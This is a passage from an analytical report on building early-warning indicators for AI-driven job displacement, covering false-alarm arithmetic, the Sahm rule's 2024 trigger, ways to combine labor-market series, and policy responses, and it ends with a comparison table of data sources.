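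Suppose AI-driven disruption begins in 2% of quarters, or about once every 12 years. An indicator catches 80% of these cases, but it also fires in 10% of the quarters when nothing is happening. In 1,000 quarters there are 20 real cases, and the indicator catches 16 of them. The other 980 quarters produce 98 false alarms, so an alarm is right 16 times out of 114:

$$P(\text{disruption}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.02}{0.8 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.98} \approx 14\%$$

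Quiet quarters outnumber real cases 49 to 1, so even a modest error rate produces many false alarms. Cutting false alarms therefore helps more than catching more cases. If an indicator caught every case, 17% of its warnings would be right. If it caught only 80% of cases but gave half as many false alarms, 25% would be right.

The 2% is made up, and the answer depends heavily on it. If disruption began in 10% of quarters, the same alarm would be right 47% of the time. Two analysts can therefore agree on how accurate an indicator is and still disagree about whether to believe its warning, if one of them already thought disruption was more likely.

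Suppose a warning goes out only when two such indicators both fire. If their errors are independent, both catch a real case 64% of the time and both fire falsely in 1% of quiet quarters. That gives 12.8 correct alarms and 9.8 false ones per 1,000 quarters, so an alarm is right about 57% of the time. But the warning misses 36% of real cases instead of 20%. If the two indicators always fire together, an alarm is still right only 14% of the time.

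Most real pairs are somewhere in between. If the second indicator repeats half of the first one's false alarms and confirms 90% of its correct ones, an alarm from both is right only 23% of the time. Indicators that share a data supplier are likely to overlap like this. For example, *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) cautions that its AI-activity measures all come from LinkedIn's members, so a change in who uses LinkedIn could move them together. Two studies that both buy job adverts from Lightcast have the same problem.

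### Early warnings and reliable ones

Recession researchers face the same trade-off and have more cases to learn from. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) committee that dates US recessions announces them an average of 6.3 months after they start, according to *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests* (Michaillat, 2025). It took 11 months to announce the recession that began in January 2008. The committee waits so that it won't have to change its mind later.

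Michaillat tried to detect recessions faster using only the unemployment and job vacancy rates, which agencies barely revise. He smoothed and combined the two series in 95,832 ways and looked for two thresholds for each combination. A reading above the lower threshold is an early warning, and one above the upper threshold is a final warning. Between the thresholds, the probability of a recession rises linearly from 0 to 100%. With made-up thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7, a reading of 0.4 would mean a 25% probability.

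He then tested the method on each recession since 1978, using only earlier data to choose the indicator. On average, early warnings came 5.2 months before the NBER's announcement, about a month after the recession began. Final warnings, which required certainty, came 4.8 months after the recession began, only a month and a half ahead of the NBER.

Michaillat also compared 34 ways of choosing among indicators that fit the past equally well. Choosing those that gave the earliest warnings worked worst on new recessions. This result weakens the case for favoring freelance data if the main argument is that freelance contracts fell first.

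*Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data* (2026) found a similar pattern among rules that had made no errors on past Japanese recessions. Rules that warned earlier were much less consistent in their timing. Even the timing of the most consistent rule, which had almost no delay on average, had a standard deviation of 2.7 months.

### The Sahm rule in 2024

Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, created the best-known recession rule, the Sahm rule, in 2019. It fires when the three-month average of the unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest level in the previous 12 months. It fired by the fourth month of all nine recessions since 1960, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024). The Service also lists a trigger in November 1976 with no recession and two others that came before a recession had started,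 though J.P. Morgan called the rule 100% accurate before the pandemic.

The Sahm rule signaled a recession again in July 2024. Unemployment averaged 4.13% over the latest three months (4.0%, 4.1% and 4.3%), and the lowest three-month average in the previous year was 3.6%. FRED's *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator* shows the reading rising from 0.43 in June to 0.53 in July. The NBER has not declared a recession for that period.

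The rule triggered by a small margin. If July's rate had been 4.1%, the same as June's, the reading would have been 0.47, too low to trigger it. Based on BLS's calculation of how many survey responses it takes to move the national rate, different answers from fewer than 100 people could have kept the rule from triggering.

Just before the trigger, Sahm told Fortune (2024) that the pandemic and immigration had shifted the supply of workers and that her rule was probably overstating the weakness. When more people look for work, unemployment can rise without anyone losing a job. That explained only part of the increase, because people who had lost jobs accounted for almost two-thirds of it, according to the Congressional Research Service. Even so, output was growing and layoffs were still below their pre-pandemic level.

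Adding a second series didn't prevent the mistake. Michaillat's method, which also uses vacancies, wrongly signaled a recession during the 2023–2024 slowdown too. Vacancies were falling from an extraordinary post-pandemic high while unemployment was rising from an extraordinary low, which is probably why both series pointed to a recession.

For AI-driven displacement, the rule's missed warnings could be a bigger problem than its false alarms. If unemployment rose steadily by 0.4 points a year, the reading would be 0.4 every month, and unemployment could go from 4% to 8% in ten years without triggering the rule.

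A hiring freeze may barely move the unemployment rate. Pringle's *I just don’t have a good feeling about this* (2026) reports that Sahm warned against leaning on her rule in the current cycle, because very low hiring can hurt people looking for work even when there are few layoffs. The rule's reading was 0.35 at the time. By November 13 it was 0.00, according to EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no alarms across four measures in November* (2026), although the payroll gap among young workers in exposed jobs was still wide in the latest data.

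Employ America's *Even If Sahm Rules Might Not Be Right This Time* argues that people design all such rules to avoid false alarms, so some risk of recession always remains when the rules haven't been triggered. That makes them useful for responding to a recession but not for preventing one.

### Ways to combine the series

#### Requiring agreement

The simplest method is to warn only when several sources agree. Michaillat's current indicator takes the smaller of the rise in unemployment and the fall in vacancies. If unemployment is up 0.6 points and vacancies are down 0.2, the reading is 0.2, so neither series can trigger a warning alone.

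The sources should come from different points on the path from AI use to household hardship. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) distinguishes three forms of displacement that appear in different data. Layoffs show up in unemployment claims, pay cuts in wage data, and hiring freezes in job postings. Chen expects hiring freezes to come first and to be the hardest to detect, because nobody records a job that a firm didn't create. A warning that required all three signals would therefore come very late.

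Freelance contracts and payroll records are probably the best pair of signals available now. Lost search traffic distorts Upwork's numbers and missing job titles limit ADP's, and there is no reason for those errors to coincide. But higher interest rates could reduce both freelance work and payroll employment, so a fall in both would be stronger evidence against faulty data than against causes other than AI. Adding a measure of output, such as an insurer's claims volume, would help rule out weak demand.

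Freelance work might fall a year before payroll employment, so the rule has to allow a delay between the two signals. If the second signal can arrive at any time within four quarters of the first, an indicator that gives a false alarm in 10% of quarters has a 34% chance of giving at least one in that period. With the earlier error rates, a warning would then be right less than 30% of the time, down from 57%. The rule therefore needs a fairly precise estimate of the lag, which nobody has measured.

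#### A weighted index

An index converts each series to a common scale, usually the number of standard deviations from its normal level, and takes a weighted average:

$$I_t = \sum_k w_k z_{k,t}$$

An average of the signals uses more information than an agreement rule because a source just below its threshold still counts. But one extreme value can dominate the average. With three equally weighted series, a reading of 4.5 in one and zero in the others gives an index of 1.5, the same as a reading of 1.5 in all three. A single month like May 2026, when AI accounted for 40% of the job cuts that Challenger recorded, could have this effect. Capping each series at, say, 2 would limit it.

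Choosing the weights is the main difficulty, because forecasters normally estimate them from past events, which AI-driven disruption lacks. Even with 15 recessions to draw on, Michaillat gives equal weight to his indicators whenever he averages several. These all come from the same two data series, and statistically optimal weights would be unstable with such similar inputs.

#### One common movement

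The most elaborate method is a mixed-frequency factor model. It treats each series as a multiple of one hidden number, such as the strength of the labor market on a given day, plus noise of its own:

$$x_{i,t} = \lambda_i f_t + e_{i,t}$$

Here $f_t$ is the hidden number, $\lambda_i$ is how strongly series $i$ responds to it, and $e_{i,t}$ is the noise. The model treats a quarterly figure as an average of $f$ over the quarter's days, so it can use daily, monthly and quarterly data together. On days with no new data, the estimate carries forward. The Philadelphia Fed publishes an index of business conditions built this way from series that include weekly unemployment claims, monthly payrolls and quarterly output.

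The noisier a series is, the less each new reading moves the estimate. Suppose the current estimate is 0 with a variance of 1, and a social-media index arrives with a reading of 2 and a noise variance of 3. The model gives the new reading a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or a quarter, so the estimate rises to 0.5 and its variance falls to 0.75. Then a payroll reading of 2 arrives with a noise variance of 0.75. It gets a weight of one half, and the estimate rises to 1.25.

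This method handles late and irregular data better than the others. But the strongest common movement in labor market data is the business cycle, so a model using raw postings, payrolls and claims would produce a recession index. To track AI's effects, analysts would need to use the gaps between jobs more and less exposed to AI instead. They would also need years of stable history to estimate $\lambda_i$, and many of the private series are short, include the pandemic, or have drifted as Google's search data did.

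### No past cases to tune on

Michaillat tested indicators against the 15 recessions since 1929, and 1,028 of them detected every recession without error. Past recessions alone therefore can't determine which indicator to use, but they can rule some out. None of the 4,356 indicators based only on unemployment got all 15 right. For displacement caused by modern AI, there are no agreed cases to test indicators against.

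Analysts could still estimate a warning rule's false-alarm rate. Language models could not have displaced many workers before late 2022, so any alarm the rule would have given between, say, 2012 and 2021 was false. The estimate would, however, come from a decade with its own peculiarities.

The share of real cases a rule would catch is harder to estimate. A researcher could edit old data, for example by removing 10% of claims clerks from the 2015–2019 records over two years, and see how soon the rule fires. This would show whether the rule can detect the kind of disruption the researcher imagined.

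### What people have built or proposed

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's AI Economic Indicators come closest to a working warning system. Besides the Canaries Dashboard, they include an Adoption Monitor, which collects surveys of AI use from several countries, and a Transformation Tracker, which follows 12 series that should move if AI were causing explosive economic growth. As of May 2026, the lab rated the evidence as absent in seven, mild in three and strong in two.

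The ratings depend heavily on the rule used to assign them. For example, the share of national income that goes to owners of capital was rated "strong" just for continuing a rise that began long before generative AI. The tracker is about growth rather than job losses, and the lab doesn't combine its three parts into a single warning.

Chen's paper has the most explicit tests. It models a spiral in which firms replace workers, workers spend less, and the resulting pressure on profits leads firms to replace more workers. In 2,000 simulated runs, the typical outcome was benign, but about 14% ended with a shortfall in demand of more than 30%. Chen calls this a stress test rather than a forecast, and lists eleven predictions, each with a data source and a condition that would refute it. Four are below.

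| Prediction | What to watch | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed white-collar workers lose ground | Unemployment and pay by occupation | Faster pay growth or lower unemployment than in comparison jobs through 2028 |
| New work fails to replace lost work | New job categories, postings for jobs that complement AI | Such jobs absorb workers as fast as in earlier waves of automation |
| AI agents route payments around card networks | Card fees and payments in stablecoins (digital tokens tied to a currency) | Stablecoins stay under 5% of card volume and card fees hold steady through 2028 |
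| Prime mortgages sour in AI-exposed cities | Loans 90 or more days late among borrowers with credit scores of 780 or more in technology hubs | A rate at or below the national average |

Stating these conditions in advance is an improvement on most commentary about AI and jobs, but some of them need revising. Exposed workers normally have lower unemployment than others, so the first prediction could fail on its condition even while their advantage was shrinking. The condition should refer to the change in the gap. Chen's early evidence for the prediction is also weak. Across 22 occupational groups, pay grew more slowly in exposed jobs from 2019 to 2023, but about 60% of that difference was already present in 2015–2019, and the rest was not statistically significant.

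The payments prediction concerns card companies' profits, and analysts could learn little about employment from it. The mortgage prediction is more relevant, but a borrower who is 90 days late no longer has a credit score of 780, so analysts would have to use the score from when the loan began.

Chen's illustration of mortgage risk also assumes a heavily indebted borrower, who spends two-thirds of their income on debt payments. A 20% pay cut raises this borrower's default probability from 2.1% to 18.1%. For someone who spends a third of their income on debt, the same formula gives a default probability of almost zero even after a 30% pay cut. Prime mortgages would therefore probably react to layoffs but hardly at all to pay cuts, which makes them a late signal.

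FinMango, a financial-health nonprofit, has proposed a narrower test. It would combine AI exposure with web searches that suggest household stress, then check whether the result predicts each state's unemployment in highly exposed occupations one to three months later. FinMango plans to publish the method before looking at outcomes, so that nobody can pick the lag that looks best. It has no results yet and does not claim that AI causes the stress.

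This test may fail because the outcome data are too noisy. For an occupation of 350,000 workers, the monthly household survey reaches only about two people per state. Pooling many occupations would help, but if the search signal still didn't appear to lead the outcome, the reason could be noise in the survey rather than a useless signal.

Other proposals would give the job to government. GovAI's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* suggests ways for the Labor Department's AI Workforce Research Hub to collect data and analyze it frequently. Anthropic (2026), in its economic policy framework, calls for a small government unit that would track AI through the economy, sector by sector, and flag the signals that should trigger a response.

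### Why set thresholds in advance?

An analyst who chooses the threshold after seeing the data can nearly always find one that gives the desired answer, because there are dozens of series, several exposure scores and many possible lags to choose from. People on both sides of the argument also have money or reputations at stake. Massenkoff and McCrory make a similar case for their exposure measure, saying, according to Axios, that groundwork laid before effects appear should be more reliable than analysis done afterward.

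The other reason is speed. Sahm designed her rule to trigger payments automatically, so Congress wouldn't have had to debate whether a recession had begun. Brookings' *Direct stimulus payments to individuals* describes her proposal for annual payments, worth about 0.7% of GDP in total, once unemployment had risen by 0.5 percentage points.

But if that proposal had been law in July 2024, the government would have sent out roughly $200 billion while the economy was growing and inflation was above the Federal Reserve's target. A fixed threshold guards against wishful thinking, but it can be wrong if the economy has changed since it was set. A reasonable compromise is to make cheap, reversible steps automatic and require a review with a short deadline before expensive ones.

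### What a warning could trigger

How reliable an alarm has to be depends on the response it triggers. If 14% of alarms are correct, there are about six false alarms for every correct one, so responding is worthwhile if the benefit in a real case is more than about six times the loss from responding to a false alarm. If 57% are correct, the benefit only has to be more than about three-quarters of that loss.

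Closer surveys easily meet the lower bar. If freelance work and postings for claims clerks both fell, BLS could interview a few thousand current and former clerks about who does the work now. The interviews would also help show whether AI caused the decline. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* describes attribution as doubtful when the law simply asks employers whether AI caused a layoff.

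Funding retraining requires stronger evidence and earlier warning. Chen estimates that retraining and similar reforms take 3 to 10 years to work and new transfer programs take 1 to 3 years, while existing unemployment insurance responds within about six months. Getting a signal two months before the official data makes little difference to a program that takes three years. Passing the law and building the program beforehand would save far more time than any of these indicators.

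Acting too soon does harm besides wasting money. Retraining someone out of an occupation that later recovers wastes a year of their time. Anthropic's framework notes that tax credits for keeping workers can prop up unproductive firms, and that the evidence on traditional government retraining is mixed. Repeated false alarms would also make officials less likely to respond to a real one.

Acting too late can be worse, because governments are bad at building benefit systems during a crisis. *AI Is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026), from the workers' rights group NELP, uses the pandemic as a warning against waiting. According to Anthropic, many states' old computer systems were overwhelmed by the claims, took months to deliver emergency benefit extensions and paid out billions of dollars improperly.

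Longer unemployment benefits are the easiest response to automate, since a federal program already extends them when a state's unemployment is high. Anthropic argues that the program's triggers can fire late and unevenly, and suggests making extensions automatic and uniform across states. Longer benefits would suit a temporary shock better than a permanent one. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* notes that unemployment insurance was not designed for structural change. Unemployment insurance also does nothing for graduates who never got a first job.

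Anthropic's framework ties its responses mainly to the national unemployment rate, with tiers at about 5%, about 10%, and above historical peaks. These thresholds are simple but would miss concentrated displacement. If unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers doubled to 6%, as in Massenkoff and McCrory's white-collar recession scenario, the national rate would rise by only 0.75 points. From a starting rate of about 4%, that would leave the country in the lowest tier. The framework also recommends watching wages, underemployment and labor force participation, but sets no thresholds for them. A better trigger would use unemployment or hiring in exposed occupations, pooled across enough of them to give a usable sample.

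### The sources compared

The delay in this table is the time until people outside the company or agency can see the data. "Evidence of lead" means evidence that the source's data change before official employment figures do.

| Source | Delay | Evidence of lead | Main source of noise | Who is missing | Ability to point to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI usage logs | Months between releases | None tested | Who uses the platform | Users of other AI products | Direct on use, none on job loss |
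| Freelance platforms | About 6 weeks after the quarter | Fell by mid-2023, link to staff jobs untested | Lost search traffic, changing mix of jobs | Employees, freelancers with direct clients | Moderate, by type of work |
| Number of job postings | Days | Disputed, as the fall may predate ChatGPT | Ghost jobs, reposting | Jobs that firms fill without advertising | Weak to moderate |
| Wording of postings | Days, plus time for analysis | None tested | AI-written adverts, changing employers | People already in the job | Moderate but ambiguous |
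| Payroll records | 17 days for totals, about 6 weeks by age and occupation | Days for totals, plausible but unconfirmed for young workers | Missing job titles, changing clients | Freelancers, most very small firms | Best of the private sources, still disputed |
| Unemployment claims | 5 days for totals, longer by occupation | Weeks ahead of the jobs report | Benefit rules, reporting errors | Freelancers, new graduates | Weak, broad groups only |
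| Layoff announcements and notices | Days | Up to 60 days for legal notices | A few large employers | Hiring freezes, small layoffs | Direct but unreliable |
| Pay deposits | Days after the month ends | Almost none for total jobs | Growth in the bank's own customers | People whom nobody hired | Weak, industry at best |
| Card and mortgage debt | 5 to 6 weeks after the quarter | Usually lags job loss by months | Old debts, student loans, lending standards | People living on savings | Almost none |
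| Small-dollar loans | No regular public series | None, as defaults follow years of decline | Growth of the apps | Most exposed workers | Almost none |
| Web searches | Days | Little in calm periods, FinMango's test not yet run | Search-engine changes, news | Workers who don't search | Weak |
| Social posts | Days, when researchers have access | Up to 2 weeks for claims | Bots, spam, lost access | People who don't post | Almost none |
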